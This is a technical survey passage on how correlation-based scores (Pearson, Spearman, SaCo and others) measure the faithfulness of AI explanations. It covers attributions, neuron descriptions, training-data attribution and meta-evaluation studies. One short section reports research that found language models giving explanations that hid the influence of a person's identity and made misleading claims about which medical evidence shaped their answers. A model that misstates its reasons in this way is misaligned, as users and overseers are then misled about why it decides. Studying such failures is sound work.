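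Stronger evidence against Spearman comes from the settings with estimated labels, which are probabilities and so should rarely tie. On the same output neurons, Pearson had an area of 0.974 and Spearman 0.021. Nearly every photograph has a tiny activation and a tiny estimated probability of showing a given class, and the order of these tiny values affects Spearman far more than the few photographs with large values do. Spearman is therefore a poor metric for rare concepts, but the averages of 64.1%, 49.2% and 0.085 exaggerate how poorly it performs when tied values are given their average rank.

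Results on more common concepts fit this explanation. One data set of bird photographs labels details such as wing colour, each present in at least 5% of the images. On this data set, Spearman correlation fell for every neuron in the missing-labels test and for 88% to 91% of neurons in the extra-labels test. Its area on known functions was 0.42 for one model and 0.22 for another, still about half of Pearson's 0.89 and 0.47.

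### Oversampling strong activations

Labelling inputs costs money, and a random sample may contain none that activate a rare neuron. Bills and colleagues therefore used top-and-random sampling, which mixes the top-activating inputs with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 random inputs. Pearson correlation fails the extra-labels test with this sampling.

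This happens because the sample rarely contains an input that exposes an overly general description. For a neuron that responds to one input in a thousand, the test adds wrong labels to about one in a thousand of the remaining inputs. The chance that at least one of 25 random inputs has a wrong label is therefore about 2.5%, close to the 2.7% of simulated trials in which the score fell. When the concept was present in one input in ten, both figures were 93%. The difference comes from the sample, since the coefficient is the same in both cases.

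*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the descriptions that Bills and colleagues reported for the top 0.6% of neurons, ranked by GPT-4's own scores. As predictions of when each neuron would activate, the descriptions had a precision of 0.64, so over a third of the predicted activations did not occur. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the high scores and this precision to a sampling method that hides false positives.

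A tester can oversample and then correct for it by weighting each input according to how common such inputs really are. Bricken and colleagues tried this with Spearman correlation, but rare concepts were again a problem. Their features were typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to random excerpts on which the feature was off. Many scores dropped close to zero, and a description could score well by almost always predicting zero. Pearson correlation suits such weights better, because a rare large activation keeps its influence on r.

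A correlation estimated from a small sample remains imprecise even with reweighting. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) planned a study in which people would label inputs chosen by importance sampling, which favours informative inputs and then reweights them. With 180 inputs per neuron and three raters per input, at a cost of about $2.20 per description, the expected error in the correlation was 20% to 25%, depending on how the raters' answers were combined.

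### The pointwise mutual-information metric

Mutual information averages over all inputs and ignores the direction of a relation. Weighted pointwise mutual information, one of the 18 metrics, has neither property. It considers only the inputs that strongly activate the neuron and adds up

log cᵢ − λ log c̄,

where cᵢ is the estimated probability that input i contains the concept, c̄ is the average of that probability over all inputs, and λ is a setting that the tester chooses. The first term rewards a description that fits the activating inputs. The other penalises a concept for being common.

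Oikarinen and colleagues call the metric's result inconclusive. It passed the extra-labels test on every simulated neuron, but on real neurons its pass rate was close to 100% in some settings and 0% in others, including the output layers of both language models. The formula explains the failures, because extra labels fall mostly on inputs outside the sum and so can lower the score only by raising c̄. Doubling c̄ subtracts λ log 2 from each term, so the penalty is zero if λ is zero and may be too small to count if λ is small. In most settings, the researchers had chosen the λ with which the metric best identified the known functions of a few held-out neurons, and that value was not always large enough to penalise general descriptions.

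These results say little about mutual information between attribution sums and prediction changes, because the pointwise metric uses neither quantity.

### From neuron descriptions to attributions

A removal test resembles a test of a rare neuron when few removals change the prediction much. Suppose one pixel mostly determines a prediction, every other pixel has a tiny effect, and an explanation assigns all the attribution to that one pixel. The attribution sum then takes only two values, depending on whether the removed group includes that pixel. The formula for the highest Spearman correlation therefore applies again, with p as the share of groups that include it.

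At Quantus' default group size, p is 29% for the digit image described earlier but 0.4% for the photograph. The highest possible Spearman correlation therefore falls from 0.78 to 0.12, although the explanation is just as good. Pearson correlation stays close to 1 for both images as long as at least one group includes the pixel. For the photograph, there is a 64% chance that none of the 100 default groups includes it, in which case all the attribution sums are zero and neither coefficient is defined.

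Removing single words from a long text produces similarly sparse changes in the prediction. When many features matter and each removed group contains a fair number of them, most removals change the prediction noticeably, and the case against Spearman correlation largely no longer applies. A tester can plot the prediction changes before choosing a coefficient to see which situation applies.

The label tests also cover only some of the errors that matter in attributions. A description is usually right or wrong about whether an input contains a concept, whereas an attribution has a sign and a size. Pearson's success shows that it reacts to missing and spurious credit when the data are sparse, but not that it is the better choice when an explanation has the right order but distorted sizes, as happens under saturation.

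### Attributing predictions to training examples

Training-data attribution gives each training example a number for its contribution to a model's output on a test input. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score, which became the usual way to test these attributions. The tester draws equal-sized random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each one, and records its output on the test input. The score is the Spearman correlation between these outputs and each subset's total attribution, averaged over test inputs.

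This is the subset design of a removal test, applied to training examples instead of input features. The tester adds up the scores of the examples that remain, but since all subsets have the same size, the correlation is the same as for the examples removed. Each pair takes far more compute, because it requires at least one full training run. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough.

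The linear datamodeling score is based on the idea that good attributions should predict what would happen if the training set changed. The paper that defines the score does not argue for Spearman over Pearson in the definition, and the reasoning could support either. "Linear" refers to adding up the attributions, an assumption that most methods of this kind make. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that, because of this assumption, the score cannot distinguish between models that have the same individual attributions but different interactions between training examples.

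The choice of coefficient makes little difference here. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, computed the score both ways in 220 settings, covering an image classifier and two language models, and the results never differed by much more than 0.02. The pairs were close to jointly normal, in which case

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2),

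and ρ and r can differ by at most 0.018. Approximate normality is plausible because each subset contains thousands of training examples with small effects, and sums of many small effects tend towards a normal distribution.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, report both coefficients for four attribution methods on GPT-2, using 400 retrained models and 50 test inputs.

| Method | Spearman | Pearson |
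|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

The methods rank in the same order on both correlations. For the last three methods, the gaps between the two correlations are two to three times what the formula for normal data gives, so the data are only approximately normal. Vary and colleagues also found the largest departures from normality on the text collection used in this experiment. No gap is nearly as large as the difference between MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, and the approximations that need less compute.

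Vary and colleagues report their final results as Spearman correlations, but they do much of their work with Pearson because they can use its formula to work out how random noise affects the score. Retraining on the same subset with a different random seed changes the output. If the variance of this noise is λ times the variance due to the choice of subset, and the tester averages R runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R). For the image classifier, λ was 3.43, so with the usual five runs even perfect attributions would have an expected score of only 0.77, however many subsets the tester used. Vary and colleagues estimated λ and divided out its effect, which let them reproduce the standard five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

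Spearman correlation has a further bias in small samples, which averaging over test inputs does not remove. For normal data with r = 0.5, the true Spearman correlation is 0.483, but the average over samples of 32 subsets is 0.469. Without ties, the estimate

( (M + 1)ρ − 3τ ) / (M − 2)

is unbiased, where M is the number of subsets and ρ and τ are the sample Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau. On the image classifier, this correction made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 without it. The same formula works for removal tests with no tied values, but at 100 removals the bias is only about 0.004.

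### Language models' stated reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and two tests of these explanations use Pearson correlation. Siegel, Camburu, Heess and Perez-Ortiz introduced the correlational counterfactual test in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). The tester inserts a word into the input and measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers shift. The tester then checks whether the explanation mentions the word, and correlates the shifts with the mentions over many insertions.

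An earlier version of the test used only insertions that changed the model's answer and counted how often the explanation left out the inserted word. It ignored large shifts in probability that did not change the answer, and an explanation that repeated the entire input would have passed. Correlation addresses both faults because it uses the size of every shift and does not reward an explanation for mentioning everything.

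A mention is either present or absent, so r depends on the difference between the average shift for mentioned words and the average for unmentioned ones. Having only two values also limits how high r can go. If the shifts are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the model mentions exactly the words in the top half, r is 0.87. If it mentions only the top tenth, r is 0.52. A model that gives brief explanations can therefore score lower than one that gives longer explanations, even if both mention the most influential words first. Switching to Spearman correlation would not help, because it has the same values for evenly spread shifts.

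*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness, Guttag and Kıcıman, 2025) works with concepts instead of single words. For a question about two people, the concepts might include their genders and their actions. A second language model rewrites the question with one concept changed. The tester measures how much this changes the distribution of the first model's answers, and how often the first model's explanations imply that the concept influenced its answer. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in a question. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the method found explanations that hid the influence of a person's identity, and on medical questions it found misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers.

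A single question has only a few concepts, so a correlation computed across them is very imprecise. With four concepts and no real relation, r has a standard deviation of 0.58. Matton and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which pools information across questions.

The main argument for Pearson correlation in removal tests, that attributions should add up to prediction changes, does not apply to either of these tests. A concept with twice the effect need not appear in twice as many explanations. A model that mentioned every concept above some threshold of influence, and no others, would be explaining its reasons honestly, yet r would usually be below 1. Pearson correlation is still a reasonable choice if the tester mainly wants to catch explanations that leave out a large influence, because large effects carry the most weight in r.

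## Testing faithfulness scores against known and random explanations

A faithfulness score can be wrong, so researchers have tested the scores too. They check whether a score gives a good result for an explanation known to be correct and a poor one for a random explanation, whether it ranks methods consistently across inputs, and whether it agrees with other scores of the same property. Only some of the tested scores use a correlation.

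### Models with known explanations

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) trained a logistic regression on synthetic data and took each feature's value times its coefficient as the correct attribution. They then shuffled a growing share of the explanations between inputs. A good score should get worse each time that share increases.

Of the three scores they tested, only ablation got steadily worse. Ablation perturbs features cumulatively in order of attribution and measures how quickly the model's performance falls. The other two were the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which perturbs the top k features and averages the change in output, and bottleneck distance, which compares the overall shape of sets of explanations without perturbing anything. None of the three correlates attributions with prediction changes, so the results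 don't apply directly to Pearson or Spearman correlation, but the same design could test them.

Barr and colleagues expected the correct attributions, which use a baseline of zero, to rank above those computed from medians, training samples and other references. But attributions with another baseline can be just as exact for a linear model, so a score that ranks them higher is not necessarily wrong.

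Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees to test scores that include correlations. A tree predicts by testing one pixel at a time along a path, so they assigned importance only to the pixels on that path. They calculated each pixel's importance from impurity, a measure of how mixed the training labels are at each step. The 128 × 128 pixel images showed circles, squares and crosses on either a black background or a photographed texture. The table gives average scores over 2,000 images of each kind, and "ideal" is the value they expected for a perfect explanation. Region perturbation measures how far the output falls as regions are removed in order of importance.

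| Score | Ideal | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the scores is reliable enough for real use. That conclusion depends on the explanations being perfect, which is doubtful because impurity describes how useful a pixel was for sorting the training images, not how much it contributed to one prediction.

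Suppose a path tests a black pixel with an importance of 5 and a white pixel with an importance of 3, and the tester replaces pixels with black, as Quantus does by default for faithfulness correlation. Blacking out the first pixel changes nothing. If the second pixel is the only one that changes the output when blacked out alone, r over all 16,384 pixels is about 0.51. This low score is correct, because the explanation gives the highest importance to a pixel that has no effect when blacked out. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to a flaw in the score.

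### Random explanations

Comparing against random attributions avoids this problem because nobody has to decide what the perfect explanation is. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates the more faithful of two explanations as better. In practice, according to Shanklin and colleagues, the study measured how often each score rated faithful explanations above random ones. Choosing by coin flip would give a diagnosticity of 0.5.

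A score with a diagnosticity near 1 may still be a poor way to choose between two reasonable methods, because a random explanation is easy to beat. Suppose one explanation has a true r of 0.30, another is unrelated to the model, and the tester scores each on its own 100 random removals. The first will score higher about 99% of the time. If the true values are instead 0.35 and 0.30, the better explanation will score higher only about 65% of the time.

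Some common scores fail even the easier test. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested four scores that remove pixels cumulatively, using three image data sets and three models. Random attributions scored about as well as several advanced methods, and better than some.

For example, removing 30% of the pixels from one photograph lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the order of removal came from an explanation or was random, so all later removals added nearly the same amount to each method's average.

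Wu and colleagues propose the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo). The tester sorts the pixels by attribution, divides them into K groups of equal size, and removes each group separately by replacing its pixels with the image's mean value. For every pair of groups, the tester takes the difference between their attribution sums. The difference counts as positive if removing the group with the larger sum lowers the model's confidence at least as much as removing the other, and as negative otherwise. SaCo is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

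SaCo can also be calculated for single features instead of pixel groups. Explanation Q from the first table gives four features attributions of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and removing each one lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The attribution differences add up to 7 for the four correctly ordered pairs and 3 for the two wrongly ordered pairs. SaCo is therefore (7 − 3)/10, or 0.40, compared with a Kendall's tau of 0.33 and an r of −0.10.

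SaCo uses the sizes of the attributions but only the order of the changes in prediction. If removing feature 1 lowered the output by 1,200 instead of 12, Q would still score 0.40, although its attribution for that feature would be far more misleading. SaCo also treats tied prediction changes as correctly ordered, so if every removal has the same effect, SaCo is 1 for any explanation that gives the groups different attribution sums. Pearson and Spearman correlation are undefined in that case.

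Random attributions received SaCo scores near zero on all three data sets. But Pearson and Spearman correlation also average zero when attributions are unrelated to prediction changes. The result therefore supports using separate removals rather than cumulative ones, but doesn't show that SaCo is better than the older coefficients.

The number of groups affects which methods rank highest. With five groups on ImageNet, an attention-based method called ATTCAT came sixth of ten, with a score of 0.32. With 20 groups it came second, with 0.36, because most of the other methods' scores fell.

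Random explanations can also provide a zero point for scores that lack one. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) explained networks that estimate which decade a global temperature map comes from, and scored each explanation method relative to uniformly random attributions. Methods that estimate each input's contribution to the output, such as Integrated Gradients, did better on faithfulness than methods that report the output's sensitivity to each input, as expected if the tests measure contributions.

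### Consistency across images and between scores

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability tests from psychology to faithfulness scores. They used a network that classifies small photographs, four attribution methods, and an edge detector that ignores the network and so should score badly. For the Pearson-based score, they removed 100 pixels one at a time from each of 10,000 images and correlated the attributions with the drops in probability. They also tested the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in probability as pixels are removed cumulatively.

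The first test ranks the methods by their scores on each image and uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the rankings agree across images. Alpha is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. Without the edge detector, alpha for the Pearson score was 0.04 with the mean colour as the replacement and 0.09 with a random colour. The highest alpha for any score was 0.48, for a version of AOPC with the edge detector included.

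A threshold of 0.65 is very strict. With two methods and many images, alpha is close to (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. Alpha reaches 0.65 only if that method wins on about 90% of images. If it won on 55% of 10,000 images, alpha would be only 0.01, yet its win rate would be ten standard errors above chance. When alpha is low, a score cannot predict which method will do best on the next image, but the average may still identify the method that wins more often.

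Sampling noise probably contributed to the low values. All the methods had average correlations close to zero. An r estimated from 100 unrelated pairs has a standard error of about 0.1, so small differences between methods on one image could easily be due to chance.

Tomsett and colleagues also compared the scores with one another. Across images, the Spearman correlation between the Pearson score and AOPC ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for a method based on the slope of the output. When they ran AOPC in reverse, removing the least relevant pixels first, its correlation with the Pearson score was between −0.09 and −0.22. Lower values are better on the reversed test, so these negative correlations show weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as further disagreement.

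Saturation may explain part of the disagreement. The reversed test removes pixels with negative attributions first, which should raise the output. SHAP and Gradient × Input did worse than a random order on this test. However, the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the probability could barely rise on those. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, both methods did better than random.

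Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, introduced MetaQuantus for testing scores in this way. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, MetaQuantus turns a set of conditions for accurate measurement into continuous ratings. Among ten faithfulness scores, pixel flipping, which removes single pixels in order of importance, did best, but not perfectly. This result is in tension with Wu and colleagues' finding that cumulative scores barely separate good explanations from random ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that such ratings depend on the chosen conditions, which researchers have not agreed on.

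Shanklin and colleagues argue that low agreement between scores isn't always a fault, because the scores may measure different quantities. If they do, more data would not bring them into agreement.

The same caution applies to SaCo. Its correlation with the four cumulative scores was only 0.18 to 0.22, while those four correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the older scores neglect faithfulness. It could also mean that the four scores resemble one another because they all remove pixels cumulatively.

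### Separating the coefficient from the procedure

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that reports Pearson-based and Spearman-based scores side by side. It applies 13 explanation methods and 17 evaluation scores to models that read documents such as forms and receipts, grouping the input into words and image patches before scoring. Four of the scores show how much can vary besides the correlation coefficient.

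| Score | Groups removed together | Values compared | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimation | One | Signed attributions and changes | Pearson |
| Faithfulness correlation | 20%, 40% or 60% | Signed attribution sums and changes | Pearson |
| Sensitivity-n | 20%, 40% or 60% | Signed attribution sums and changes | Mean squared error |
| Monotonicity correlation | 1% | Absolute attributions and squared changes | Spearman |

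The two Pearson scores ranked the methods in very similar orders, and the subset size made little difference. The Spearman score's ranking agreed only weakly with that of faithfulness estimation, the single-group Pearson score. Both scores put Occlusion and Feature Ablation well ahead of the other methods, so the two rankings must differ mostly in how they order the rest.

The Spearman score also ignores signs, so the coefficient may not be to blame. Squaring the changes has no further effect, since it leaves the order of their absolute values unchanged. Suppose removing four features changes the output by 4, 3, −2 and −1. One explanation gives attributions of 3, 4, −1 and −2, with the right signs but some sizes out of order. Another gives 4, −3, 2 and −1, with the right sizes but two wrong signs.

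| Score | Right signs | Right sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, signed values | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Spearman, signed values | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Pearson, absolute values | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Spearman, absolute values | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The middle rows show that the reversal between the first and last rows comes entirely from dropping the signs. On their own, the first and last rows suggest that Pearson and Spearman give higher scores to different explanations. *DocXEval* reports only the equivalents of those two rows, so its results cannot separate the effect of dropping the signs from the effect of changing the correlation measure.

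Its sensitivity-n score comes closer to a controlled comparison, because it uses the same kind of random subsets as faithfulness correlation but replaces r with a mean squared error. The score correlated moderately with the other faithfulness scores, at around 0.5 to 0.65. This fits the earlier calculation that squared error also penalises the wrong level and spread, but it isn't evidence about how Pearson compares with Spearman.

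Feature Ablation's lead is also weak evidence of faithfulness. The method applies Occlusion-1 to groups, and the benchmark scores it with the same groups and baselines, so it is almost guaranteed to score high when single groups are removed.

The decision-tree study has a similar problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe both of their correlation scores as Pearson-based, but they used Quantus, which defaults to Spearman for the faithfulness estimate. The gap between 0.30 and 0.49 on textured images could therefore come from the coefficient or from the different removals.

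Studies of other kinds of explanation did compare Pearson and Spearman correlation on the same data. The two gave almost the same results in the training-data experiments described earlier, but differed greatly for descriptions of rarely active neurons. A tester can make the same comparison for input attributions without extra runs of the model, by saving the pairs from one set of removals and computing both coefficients from them.

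### Errors from the baseline

No coefficient can correct for testing an explanation against the wrong baseline. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of three pixel brightnesses. The weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the brightnesses are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Relative to black, the pixels' exact contributions are 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. Relative to white, they are −0.1, −0.8 and −1.5. An explanation that is perfect for the black baseline therefore has Pearson and Spearman correlations of −1 when the tester replaces pixels with white.

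The choice of replacement colour can also have a large effect in practice. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the mean colour, the best method on AOPC changed from Gradient × Input to SHAP, and the Pearson score also ranked the methods differently. The two versions of AOPC had a correlation of only 0.57 to 0.77 across images. One reason is that setting all the pixels along an edge to the mean colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible.

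Barr and colleagues found similar effects for PGI on a data set of spam emails. When the perturbation was random noise, a random explanation got a higher PGI score than Integrated Gradients with a median baseline. Integrated Gradients also scored highest with different baselines depending on how many features were perturbed. These were baselines from the opposite class for up to 11 features, training samples for 12 to 41, and medians for more than 41.

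One response is to choose the baseline by experiment. Saifullah and colleagues replaced random portions of the input, from 10% to 80%, with different baselines and chose the one that harmed the model's performance least. For LayoutLMv3, they chose the mean colour for images and a special mask token for text. They reason that every baseline removes information, so any extra harm probably comes from confusing the model with unfamiliar inputs.

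This rule's weakness is that a baseline may do little harm because it removes little information. Replacing a pixel's colour with its neighbour's would barely affect most image classifiers, because most of the information would remain.

Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the baseline is part of what a score measures or a source of measurement error. The answer depends on what the explanation is for. If a loan notice compares an applicant with a particular approved applicant, the approved applicant's profile is the right baseline. If a heat map is only meant to show which pixels the model used, the choice between a black and a grey baseline is arbitrary, and a large difference between the resulting scores is measurement error.

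### Errors from unnatural inputs

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike the model's training data. The prediction may then change because the input is unusual, even if the removed features contained little useful information. This change still enters the correlation as an effect of the features.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) tested faithfulness scores in *F-Fidelity* by adding known amounts of noise to explanations. An explanation with more noise should score worse, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The standard score was the loss of accuracy after removing the features with the highest attributions.

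Zheng and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the important features removed. R-Fidelity removes only a random part of the important features. F-Fidelity first fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts missing, then removes a random part of the important features, up to a limit.

The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with the known ranking, combining removals of 5% to 95% of the input. A value of −1 means the score ranked all the explanations correctly.

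| Data and explanation method | Standard | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs, SmoothGrad Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Film review sentences, Integrated Gradients | −1.00 | Not reported | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the second row, the standard score ranked the explanations nearly backwards, probably because GradCAM highlights compact regions, while noise scatters the highlighted pixels across the image. Blacking out scattered pixels can disrupt the whole picture, so the worse explanations caused larger losses of accuracy. The same score ranked the explanations without error on the film reviews, which a recurrent network classified, so the severity of the problem varies greatly with the data and model.

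These scores measure accuracy, not the correlation between attributions and prediction changes, but a correlation would use the same kind of altered images. If removing scattered pixels produces large prediction changes for the wrong reason, ranking those changes, as Spearman correlation does, will not correct the error. The error could even raise the mutual information score.

Fine-tuning means that the test runs on a different model from the one the explanation describes. If fine-tuning teaches the model to rely on other features, a faithful explanation of the original may score badly. With retraining, the new model can also learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing pixels itself.

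The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 in the decision-tree study is weaker evidence about unnatural inputs. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to the textured backgrounds, where black pixels look out of place. But they trained a separate tree for those images, so the model changed too. Blacking out part of a texture also nearly always changes the input, while pixels that are already black stay the same. Some of the fall may therefore come from removals that really affected the tree's decisions.
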